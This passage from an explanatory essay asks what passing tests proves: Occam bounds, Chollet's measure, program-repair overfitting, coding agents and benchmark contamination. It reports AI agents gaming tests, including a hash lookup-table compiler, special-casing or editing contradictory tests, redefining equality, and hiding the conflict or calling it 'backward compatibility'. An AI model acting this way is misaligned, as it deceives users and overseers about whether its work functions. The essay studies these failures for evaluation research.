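where L(M) is the length of the rule and L(D | M) is the length of whatever one must add to recover the data exactly. The rule that 2 and all odd numbers are prime has a small L(M), but each exception, such as 9 or 21, makes the total longer.

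A result known as an *Occam bound* shows how much a short rule is worth. Suppose a tester draws n questions at random, and a rule that takes b bits to write down answers all of them correctly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on further questions from the same source is at most

(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

A rule with an error rate above ε gets all n random questions right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are 2ᵇ possible descriptions of b bits, so the chance that at least one such rule passes is at most 2ᵇ · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

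With 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, a 100-bit rule has an error rate of at most about 7%. A table with a one-bit answer for each question takes 1,000 bits, which raises the bound to about 70%. Flipping a coin gets half of yes-or-no questions wrong on average, so a 70% bound doesn't guarantee that the table does better than guessing.

The 7% holds even if the builder saw all 1,000 answers and tried millions of rules before finding one that fits, because the proof covers every description of that length at once. Under these conditions, fitting known results is good evidence however the rule was found. But few interesting systems have short enough descriptions. A language model with seven billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 112 billion bits, so the bound would be useless without nearly 80 billion questions or a much shorter description of the model.

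### Grue and other short descriptions

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word *grue* for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

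How complicated the grue hypothesis seems depends on the language used to state it. In English, it seems more complicated because its definition mentions a date. But speakers of a language with basic words for "grue" and its opposite, "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, and green otherwise), would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", so green would be the complicated property. Similarly, a programming language could have a one-word command that does exactly what the list version of `is_prime` does.

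The usual reply is that a program of fixed length can translate between any two general programming languages, so changing the language changes the length of a description by at most the length of that translator. That change hardly matters if the list has a million answers, but it can easily outweigh a difference of 100 bits.

The Occam bound avoids part of the problem because it requires the tester to fix the language before drawing the questions. A builder who designs the language after seeing the answers has only moved the table of answers into the language, so the criterion still depends on where the language came from. The bound also gives no basis for choosing between green and grue, because it applies only to emeralds from the same source as the sample, and no emerald in the sample comes from after the date in grue's definition.

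A short program can still contain a stored answer if the answer is itself short, such as the log₁₀(2) in the program that passes the Benford test. The Occam bound still holds for this program, which should do equally well on further questions of the same kind.

*Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* discusses a related difficulty in statistics. Fixing each of the curve's ten coefficients at its best-fitting value leaves no adjustable parameters, so Akaike's formula subtracts nothing, although the fit is as close as before. The paper's solution is to compare only models that one has some reason to consider independently of the current data, so where a model came from matters here too. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, prefer to define simplicity by the length of a message that states the theory and the data. By that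 measure, the ten fixed coefficients still add the bits needed to write them out, while log₁₀(2) adds only a few.

### Skill relative to knowledge and experience

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a third criterion in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge and its experience while learning. A high score on a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence in this sense, because a developer can get one by building in the necessary knowledge or supplying enough training data.

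In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence. The full formula also weights tasks by their value and averages over the courses of training that the system might receive. Chollet defines the last three quantities with the help of the shortest program that performs the task at the required level:

- *Priors* are the share of that program that the system's initial state already supplies.
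- *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, measured against the length of the same program. Data that it could already account for add nothing.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the program that is still missing when one has the shortest program that does best on the training situations.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. One system starts with 900 of those bits and another with 100, and each learns 100 more in training. If they reach the same skill, the first scores 0.5/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.5 and the second scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.1) = 2.5, five times as much. For a given level of skill, any part of the solution that a developer supplies therefore lowers the score. If the training situations include everything on the test, the generalisation difficulty is 0, so a system that memorises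 visible tests scores 0.

Chollet's formula conflicts with the description-length criterion in one respect. The criterion rewards finding the shortest program that fits the training examples, but if that program also passes the test, Chollet counts the task as having no generalisation difficulty. His reason is that a program prepared for unfamiliar situations may have to be longer than one that only fits past data.

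The main objection is that nobody can calculate these quantities for a large model. No algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every task, so researchers would have to rely on estimates. They would also need to know how much of an enormous body of training text bears on the task.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. The researchers presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither the test's name nor any colours, but the model's reasoning used green for 3 and magenta for 6, as the test does. They conclude that the training data contained a good deal of material about the puzzles, but they could not say how much it had helped.

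The planned remedy was ARC-AGI-3, a new version of the test that uses interactive games to compare how efficiently people and AI systems act. Counting actions is practical, but it measures only the experience a system gains during the test, not the knowledge it had beforehand.

### A network that learns from one puzzle

Prior experience is much easier to assess for a system that has almost none. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) built such a system, CompressARC, for ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which a hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet and colleagues intend the puzzles to require only ideas that children acquire before about age four, such as objects, counting and basic geometry.

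CompressARC is a network with 76,000 parameters, which start at random values. It trains on a single puzzle, without the answer, and starts afresh on the next. Liao and Gu treat the puzzle as data to compress:

1. The network turns a random input into a complete puzzle, including the unknown grid.
2. Training adjusts the network and its input to reduce the sum of two lengths: the bits needed to specify the input, and the bits needed to correct any errors in the grids that the puzzle shows.
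3. After 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes, the network's version of the unknown grid is the answer.

A program that only stored the visible grids could put anything in the unknown one. Liao and Gu expect a shorter program to fill it in correctly, because the way to save bits is to use the rule that connects the grids.

In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each box depends on its direction from the centre. Liao and Gu examined the 18 blocks of numbers that make up the network's input. By the end of training, 14 contained no information. The other four encoded the positions of the lines and the colour for each direction, which is most of what a person would need to state the rule.

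CompressARC solved 20% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set. A standard image network trained on the same puzzles, one at a time, solved 0.75%, so the small amount of data does not by itself explain the result. The score is still modest. A brute-force search through possible rules, with no learning, solved 40% of a different set of puzzles, but its designers had to supply the means of constructing those rules, which would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's formula. Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC solved 4% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

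CompressARC meets the description-length criterion only approximately, because the sum it minimises leaves out the network's parameters. Even at one bit each, these would take 76,000 bits, while the visible grids of a puzzle with three examples take at most about 21,000. The Occam bound therefore gives no guarantee for CompressARC. The evidence that it finds rules comes from its correct answers and from cases like the coloured boxes.

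CompressARC was not pretrained, but its design includes prior knowledge about the puzzles. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand so that it treats a puzzle the same way after a rotation, a reflection or a change of colours, and they included operations suited to grids, such as shifting a shape by one square. They used the public training puzzles to improve this design. CompressARC solved 34.75% of those puzzles, compared with 20% of the evaluation set. The training puzzles may be easier, but some of the difference could come from fitting the design to them.

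## Programs written to pass the tests their authors can see

In *automated program repair*, software repeatedly changes a faulty program until the program passes a set of visible tests. Because the test results are used to make the repair, passing those tests is, by Worrall's criterion, weak evidence that the repair works. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of the accepted repairs also handle inputs that no test covers.

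### Repairs that delete the problem

GenProg, one of the earliest repair systems, builds its changes, or *patches*, from code elsewhere in the same program. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 defects.

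Much of the difference came from faulty checking. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches gave the right outputs even on the visible tests. Some test scripts checked only the *exit code*, a number that a program returns when it stops, which is normally 0 if nothing went wrong. A patched program that returned 0 passed, whatever it had printed.

That left 18 defects with patches that actually passed, and for 16 of them every patch was wrong. Of the 110 passing patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one piece of the program. Deleting code can make a failing test pass if that code causes the failure and no test checks what it was meant to do. Some of the patches removed safety checks and opened new security holes.

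Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality from a program, to find out how little a patch had to do to pass the tests. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, slightly better than GenProg, even though it couldn't write new code.

They also fixed the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the defects it had repaired incorrectly. This time it produced no patches, because its earlier passes had depended on gaps in the tests. It probably failed to find correct repairs partly because few were among the changes it could make. A later system's range of possible changes included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could make only 3 of those patches.

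Later program repair systems had the same problem. Long and Rinard, in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, examined the patches that two of these systems could generate and found that there was typically at most one correct patch for a defect, while wrong patches that passed every test were orders of magnitude more common. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) reports that 11 of 84 passing patches were correct.

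Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, objected to judging repairs on the tests used to make them, because those tests cannot separate correct patches from overfitted ones. They used one set of tests to build patches and another to judge them. Their study covered 998 bugs and found that overfitted patches often broke functions that the first set barely tested, according to *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019). Tests that covered more of the program led to better patches. However, *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports that adding automatically generated tests changed the patches but hardly made them more correct.

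### The lookup-table compiler

AI coding agents now write whole programs against visible tests. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues ask agents to write 30 programs, whose reference versions range from a 1,500-line parser for a common data format to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. On average, an agent can see 59 tests of single features, and the testers hold back 93 that combine features. The reference programs pass all the tests, so a perfect score is possible on both sets.

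A separate search program can prompt an agent for new versions after its first attempt and select which to develop further. One such program, AIDE, keeps a tree of versions and prioritises those with the best visible scores.

One of the tasks is a compiler for the programming language C, with 46 visible and 299 held-out tests. In one run, OpenAI's agent Codex made use of GCC, a real C compiler already installed on the machine:

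1. It ran each visible test program through GCC and recorded the output.
2. It computed a *hash* of each program's text, a short code that almost certainly changes if any character of the text does, and stored the outputs under these hashes in a table of 2,900 lines.
3. Its own "compiler" hashes whatever program it receives, looks up the hash and writes machine instructions that print the stored output.

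This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Renaming a variable in one of the visible test programs would have been enough to make it fail.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE chose the table over the compiler because it compared only visible scores. It would have chosen the compiler if it had compared held-out scores, but then the held-out tests would have guided the search, and Zhao and colleagues would have needed new ones to judge the result.

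Another run produced a database that passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out tests, even though it contained no special-casing. The program had separate code for each kind of query operation. Each piece worked on its own, which was enough to pass the visible tests, but the pieces did not share information. For example, if a query joined a table of employees to a table of departments and then grouped the results by department, the grouping code could not find the columns that came from the join.

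The largest gaps between visible and held-out pass rates grew with program length. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points (the abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Programs of similar length, such as an emulator and a compiler, may differ greatly in how much their parts depend on one another.

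Zhao and colleagues then tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. The database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, while the compiler's rose by 25 points. Several other tasks hardly changed. The database result is imprecise because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points. Still, the mixed results resemble those from program repair. More tests help mainly when the agent could have written the right program but had no reason to.

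More searching did not reliably help either. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible score measured each piece alone, but the real aim was to train a complete model faster. The share of tasks that improved on the visible score was higher than the share that achieved the real aim by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100 steps.

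### Why a gap may only show inability

Zhao and colleagues call the difference in pass rates the "reward hacking gap". *Reward hacking* means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. But in the sample of programs they read, deliberate exploits like the compiler table were rare. Failures to combine features and mistakes in unusual cases were much more common.

Other results also point to inability. Models that scored lower on a general knowledge test had larger gaps, although their scores on the visible tests were nearly the same as those of stronger models. A gap of zero does not show that a compiler passed naturally. Some of the compilers with no gap did not work at all, while the real compiler had a gap of 10 points.

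A program can fail held-out tests even when nobody has special-cased its answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, and the compiler's developers tested it on more than 900 C programs, all of them valid. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, failing about 50 of the 299 held-out tests. Nearly all the failures came from 61 tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The compiler accepted invalid programs, and the developers' tests had never required it to reject one.

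The 83.3% also needs some care because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the same collection the developers had used, so they were not held out for this compiler.

A second held-out set could distinguish stored answers from poor design. Besides tests that combine features, the testers could write new tests of single features, similar to the visible ones but with different contents. The compiler table would fail these too. The database would probably pass most of them, because its code for each operation computes the answer.

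### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) rules out inability as an explanation by making the tests contradict the specification. For example, the specification asks for a function `is_prime`, but a test requires it to return false for 7. A correct function fails that test. An agent can pass only by adding a line such as "if n is 7, return false" or by interfering with the test, so every pass involves cheating.

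Zhong and colleagues altered tasks from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench (bugs in real software) and LiveCodeBench (competition-style programming problems). In the *one-off* version of a task, a single test has a wrong expected value. In the *conflicting* version, a correct test is accompanied by a copy that expects a different value. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered task that the original human fix or an empty patch could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version. The LiveCodeBench sets have 103 tasks each.

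Agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

The agents used four methods: they special-cased the tests, edited them, changed what counts as equal, and counted how often a function had run. GPT-5 once made an error code that compared as equal to any text, so it satisfied two tests that expected different codes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that gave one answer on the first call and another on the second. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the test, while Anthropic's mostly edited it.

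On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%. The loosest prompt asked for a function that followed the specification and passed all the tests. No function could do both, so a pass under that prompt is not clearly disobedient. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's pass rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent stop and ask for human help lowered it further, to 9%.

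Hiding the tests brought the rates on SWE-bench close to zero, because an agent can hardly special-case a test it has not seen. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs written to allow for unexpected requirements. But hiding the tests also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored this performance and prevented agents from editing the tests, but they could still special-case them.

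### Newer models and solvable tasks

Newer models have since replaced the ones in that experiment, and their behavior varies widely. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a similar experiment from October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts at impossible coding tasks, and reported the contradictory test in 238 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts. It never edited the tests, but rewrote its solution to satisfy the contradictory one. It clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 19 of the 103 cases. The same model had never chosen the shortcut when the experimenters gave it 200 written dilemmas, so asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing its behavior.

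Anthropic has tested its models on its own set of impossible problems. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a cheating rate of 37.5%, or 20.0% when the model was told not to cheat. Both rates were lower than those of all Anthropic's previous models, but they are not directly comparable with the figures from the October experiment, which used different tasks.

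More capable agents may also be better at finding answers without working them out. *CheatBench* (2026) plants clues to the answers where an agent might come across them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than newer agents did and used fewer of those they found.

An impossible task leaves the agent no honest way to pass. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) points out that whether agents take shortcuts when an honest solution exists is a separate question. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) studied this with 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. It put the visible tests in a file the agent could read and edit, and secretly held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

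Of the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers to one, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, to three. The tests for the other nine problems rejected some valid answers or contained mistakes. Codex hard-coded answers to four of these, and Claude Code to three. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model may be more likely to hard-code an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is plainly wrong.

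Claude Code also wrote 30 *heuristic solutions* to the 145 sound problems. Such a program might solve small cases properly and return 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right. Heuristic solutions are shortcuts too, even though they don't store the answer to any particular test.

A 2026 version of the study added newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and used a different set-up. It found no clear overall trend over time, although the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. Gabor and colleagues caution that the problems stayed the same while the models improved. A model that can solve a problem has less need to cheat on it, so models may now be cheating on harder problems instead.

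*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that an automated review found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of one model's attempts at repairing software during training. The overfitted attempts succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. The model probably turned to the visible tests when it was stuck, so the overfitting itself is unlikely to have caused the lower rate.

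### Finding special cases in code

Held-out tests are the easiest way to look for special-casing. In the experiment by Gabor and colleagues, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven contained reward hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts. Three of the honest attempts were too slow, and the other missed an unusual case.

Held-out tests also missed three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions, which passed every test because the benchmark rarely covered the cases they got wrong. The visible and held-out tests came from the same collection, so they shared this gap. In other cases the agent hard-coded only a few answers and failed even the visible tests, so a tester who examines only passing programs will not find these.

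A tester can search a program's text for values that also appear in the tests, without running the program. *TestJack* includes such a check. It would find all five answers in the list version of `is_prime`, but a simple search would miss the inputs in the compiler table, which contained only their hashes. Searching for test values can also raise false alarms. In one of Gabor and colleagues' examples, Claude Code's program calculated the right numbers, but the tests required a different number of decimal places for each. The program therefore compared its result with known values such as 33.4 and 929.0 to decide how to print it. Gabor and colleagues did not count this as cheating, because only the formatting came from the tests.

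The tester can also change a suspicious input slightly, for example from 29 to 37, but then needs the right output for the new input, which a trusted reference program can supply. Program repair researchers have used new inputs on a larger scale. *Astor* (2018) describes a tool called Opad, which runs patched programs on automatically generated inputs and applies two additional checks to their behaviour. Opad filtered out 321 of 427 overfitted patches. Small changes are less useful against heuristic solutions. If a program returns 0 for every large input and 0 is nearly always right, its output for the changed input will probably be right too.

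A language model can detect such a rule by reading the code. Gabor and colleagues gave several models the problem and the finished program, and asked whether the program was a reward hack, a heuristic solution or a legitimate attempt. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 made no errors and GPT-5 made one, a false alarm. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests add little to a good model judge.

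The evidence for this is thin. The comparison covered 308 programs but only 12 confirmed cases. People systematically reviewed only programs that some method had flagged, so a cheat that no method flagged would probably not appear in the error counts. The problems were also short and self-contained.

Model judges were worse at detecting cheating in larger programs. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 look for cheating in records of agents that had passed impossible tasks, which can only be passed by cheating. The two models caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, where a change can involve several files, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one case that Opus 4 missed, the task was to stop a program from relying on an outdated setting, but the altered test required that setting to take priority. The agent did what the test required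 and described this as "backward compatibility".

The full TestJack audit combines reading with testing so that the verdict does not rest on a model's judgment alone. A model reads the task and the submitted program, lists the task's requirements, and writes a new test for each one the program seems to violate. A test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the submitted program fails it. A second model then checks that the task requires the behavior being tested.

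For one submission, the benchmark's tests checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. The program made the file smaller by cutting off its end, which left it unreadable. The program contained no stored answer to search for, but it would fail a test that tries to open the file.

The audit covered 4,487 passing submissions to five coding benchmarks, from models up to GPT-5.6, and found a violation in 34.4% of them. Many of these were oversights, so the figure does not measure how often models special-cased answers. The share was lowest on SWE-bench Verified, at 7.6%, and above 40% on two benchmarks whose designers had written new tests to avoid the weaknesses of older ones.

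Seeing the submissions before writing the tests helped. On three of the benchmarks, an existing method that writes additional tests in advance caught 9.9% of the submissions the full audit had rejected. A version of TestJack that audits only a few submissions for each task and runs the resulting tests on all the others caught 72.4%. But it also rejected many more submissions in total, and the full audit had found no violation in about half of those. TestJack attributes most of this disagreement to vague task descriptions, where a test may require something the agent had no clear reason to provide.

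## Experiments that put test questions into training data

A reader can look for special-cased test answers in a program's code. A language model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, which nobody can search in the same way. If the developer publishes the training data, a researcher can search that instead, but a match shows only that the model was trained on the question. The model may not have retained it, or may have been able to answer it without that training.

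The cleanest way to measure how exposure to test questions affects a model's score is to train two copies of the model in the same way, except that one copy's training data include the questions, and then test both. The difference between their scores measures the effect of exposure, apart from chance differences between training runs.

### Answers that nobody could work out

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built a test on which a model can beat chance only through prior exposure to it. Each of the 2,048 small programming tasks leaves one value open, such as a threshold, and offers four candidates. The correct value depends on an arbitrary code printed with the task, and only a private list links codes to values.

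Singh divided the tasks into two halves and fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on the list entries for each half. (*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.) Each task could then be given to a version trained on its entry and a version that was not. Versions not trained on the entry scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Versions trained on it scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher, depending on the model and the programming language. When Singh reworded the tasks, the gains were almost unchanged, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. When Singh restructured the tables or functions in the tasks, gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points remained.

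Reasoning could not have produced these gains, so a score that stays high after the questions are reworded may still come from memory. The size of the gains is less informative because it depends on the settings. Singh trained each version on every entry 64 times and then applied the added training at less than half strength.

### Thousands of copies of one mathematics test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on text that included copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. They varied the number of copies from 0 to 3,162 and used ordinary web text for the rest of a fixed total.

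The models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum. One hundred copies is a large share of the training text, about 2% for the largest model and 20% for the smallest.

The gains disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. No model they tested this way, with up to 316 copies of the originals in its training text, solved more than 0.04% of the altered problems. Singh's gains probably survived rewording because the code was still there and the models only had to connect it with one of four values, whereas MATH requires a model to write out a whole solution.

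When a model recites a memorized solution, one wrong word can make the rest wrong too. If it has a 99% chance of continuing correctly at each token, it recites 100 tokens without error 37% of the time and 400 tokens 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues disrupted recitation by raising the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Going from no randomness to a standard amount roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

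A single copy did affect a more sensitive measure, the probability that a model assigns to the reference solutions. By this measure, almost every model that had seen one copy did better than the estimated limit for clean models with unlimited computing power. The estimate is an extrapolation from very small models, and the models that had seen one copy still could not solve the problems.

### Reworded test questions in an open model's data

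Accidental leaks are likely to be rarer and less exact than this. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose training data are public. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data, the large body of text from which the model first learns, and all of the post-training data, the smaller sets of examples that then teach it to follow instructions and solve problems.

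A program converted every text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used these lists to find the 100 texts in each of five datasets that were closest to each test question. A language model then judged which of them were duplicates. For example, one test problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. A matching training item asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. The solution to the training item also solves the test problem if each 0 is counted as 1 and each 1 as −1.

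The search found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of beginners' programming exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. Spiesberger and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because they searched so little of the pretraining data. But the first model used to judge the pairs had many chances to err, with 500 comparisons per problem, and it accepted as duplicates up to 5.5% of the pairs that the researchers themselves considered different. The CodeForces figure therefore depends heavily on a second model, which rechecked the pairs that the first had accepted.

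The MBPP figure partly reflects how common the test's problems are. Anyone who has taken a programming course would have seen much of the test by this standard. One problem asks for the volume of a sphere, and any large collection of code will contain that formula. The match the search found is a line of C or C++ that would return the wrong volume, because those languages round 4/3 down to 1.

Standard filters missed most of the duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues screened the duplicate pairs they had confirmed, using methods that several AI developers have described. The most effective method, a search for matching strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

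The search also found that the data for Olmo 3's last stage of training contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic test. Among puzzles with a grid of four by four or larger, the share was at least 70%. This stage was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises on problems and receives rewards for good answers. Olmo 3's developers had reported a ZebraLogic score, and have since corrected the error.

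Olmo 3 scored 28.4% on ZebraLogic before this last stage and 32.9% after it. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise. But the previous stage contained no copies and raised the score by more, from 18% to 28.4%. Measuring how much the copies contributed would require a version of Olmo 3 that went through the last stage without them.

### Learning the habits of one test

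To measure such effects, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a test and then gave it both halves. Some runs used exact copies and others used semantic duplicates. For MuSR, a set of 250 murder mysteries, the duplicates were new stories that followed the same logical outline as the originals. A related test served as a control. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points:

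| Test | Training items | Trained half | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | New stories, same outlines | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded puzzles | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
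| MBPP | Reworded tasks, new solutions | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on stories it had not seen in training as on those it had. Memorised answers cannot explain the improvement on unseen stories, because knowing who committed one murder doesn't help with another. Yet its score hardly changed on TrueDetective, a different test of solving mysteries, so there is no sign that it got better at solving them in general. It may instead have learned patterns specific to MuSR. The stories in MuSR all come from the same kind of outline, with branches for each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, and a model could learn to look for these. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term *shallow generalisation* for learning that extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related ones.

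A high score can therefore come from learned habits, as well as from memorisation or reasoning. Keeping half of a benchmark secret rules out memorised answers to that half, but not habits learned from the other half, so *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts training on one random half as contamination of the other. But that definition would also cover the official practice sets that some benchmarks provide, and practising on those is usually considered fair.

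There is strong evidence that the learning extended to new stories, but only weak evidence that it went no further. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective before the training, close to the 24% or so expected from guessing, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The control for ZebraLogic uses science questions rather than logic puzzles, and about half of the "unseen" ZebraLogic puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP questions also raised the score on the control, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests that the model learned something about programming in general.

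The MuSR gains also depended on which model wrote the reasoning for each story in the training data. Scores after training were four to five points lower when the smaller GPT-4.1 mini wrote it than when Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, did. Olmo 3 was therefore partly learning how a better model works through these stories. Training on texts that resembled MuSR stories but were not duplicates changed the score by less than three points, so a similar subject was not enough to produce the gains.

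Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a contamination rate that they consider realistic. From their search, they estimated that about four in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. They applied this rate to half of MuSR, so 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples were semantic duplicates. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated versions of three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than versions trained on clean examples.

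The rate is realistic for MBPP, but the search found far fewer matches for CodeForces and no duplicates of MuSR. The timing of the effect also varied. After five passes, Olmo 3 showed no gain on the unseen half, and most of its later lead came from the clean version getting worse. The results for the two Qwen models are steadier.

Training on exact copies of test questions produced both memorisation and broader learning in the same model. After training, Qwen3.5-9B scored 100% on the stories it had trained on and 75.0% on the others. The clean version scored 63.3% on those other stories.

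### Whether the effect lasts

Contamination doesn't always raise scores by much. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, reports that deliberately including test sets in a late stage of training produced gains "not as massive as could have been expected". It suggests that the ordinary text in the training mixture limited the effect.

Training on enough clean data can also raise test scores more than training on leaked questions. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of each of six tests averaged 53.3% on those tests. A version fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples and no copies averaged 42.5%, but one fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%.

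The effect can also fade when a model trains on enough other text. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, planted questions from seven multiple-choice tests and varied the amount of other text. A rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 124 million parameters, trained on twice that amount, scored 18 points higher on questions it had seen 12 times than on unseen ones. With 15 times that amount, the difference was too small to detect.

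In another run, a model trained further on five times the recommended amount of fresh text lost its advantage, even on questions it had seen 144 times. Some of the advantage remained when Bordt and colleagues instead repeated the same 100 million tokens. Larger models gained more from the same exposure. After seven billion tokens of training, the model with 124 million parameters gained 5 points from four copies of the questions, while the one with 1.6 billion gained 20.

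They also added four copies of four tests to the training data of OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. This raised OLMo-7B's scores by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

Bordt and colleagues estimated forgetting in models too large to experiment on. Many developers use a setting called *weight decay*, which shrinks all of a model's learned numbers slightly at every training step, so the direct contribution of each early step fades at a calculable rate. The small model in Bordt's experiment forgot planted questions faster than this rate. If large models do too, Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. The estimate doesn't show that models forget questions from near the end of training, which is when the ZebraLogic puzzles appeared in Olmo 3's training.

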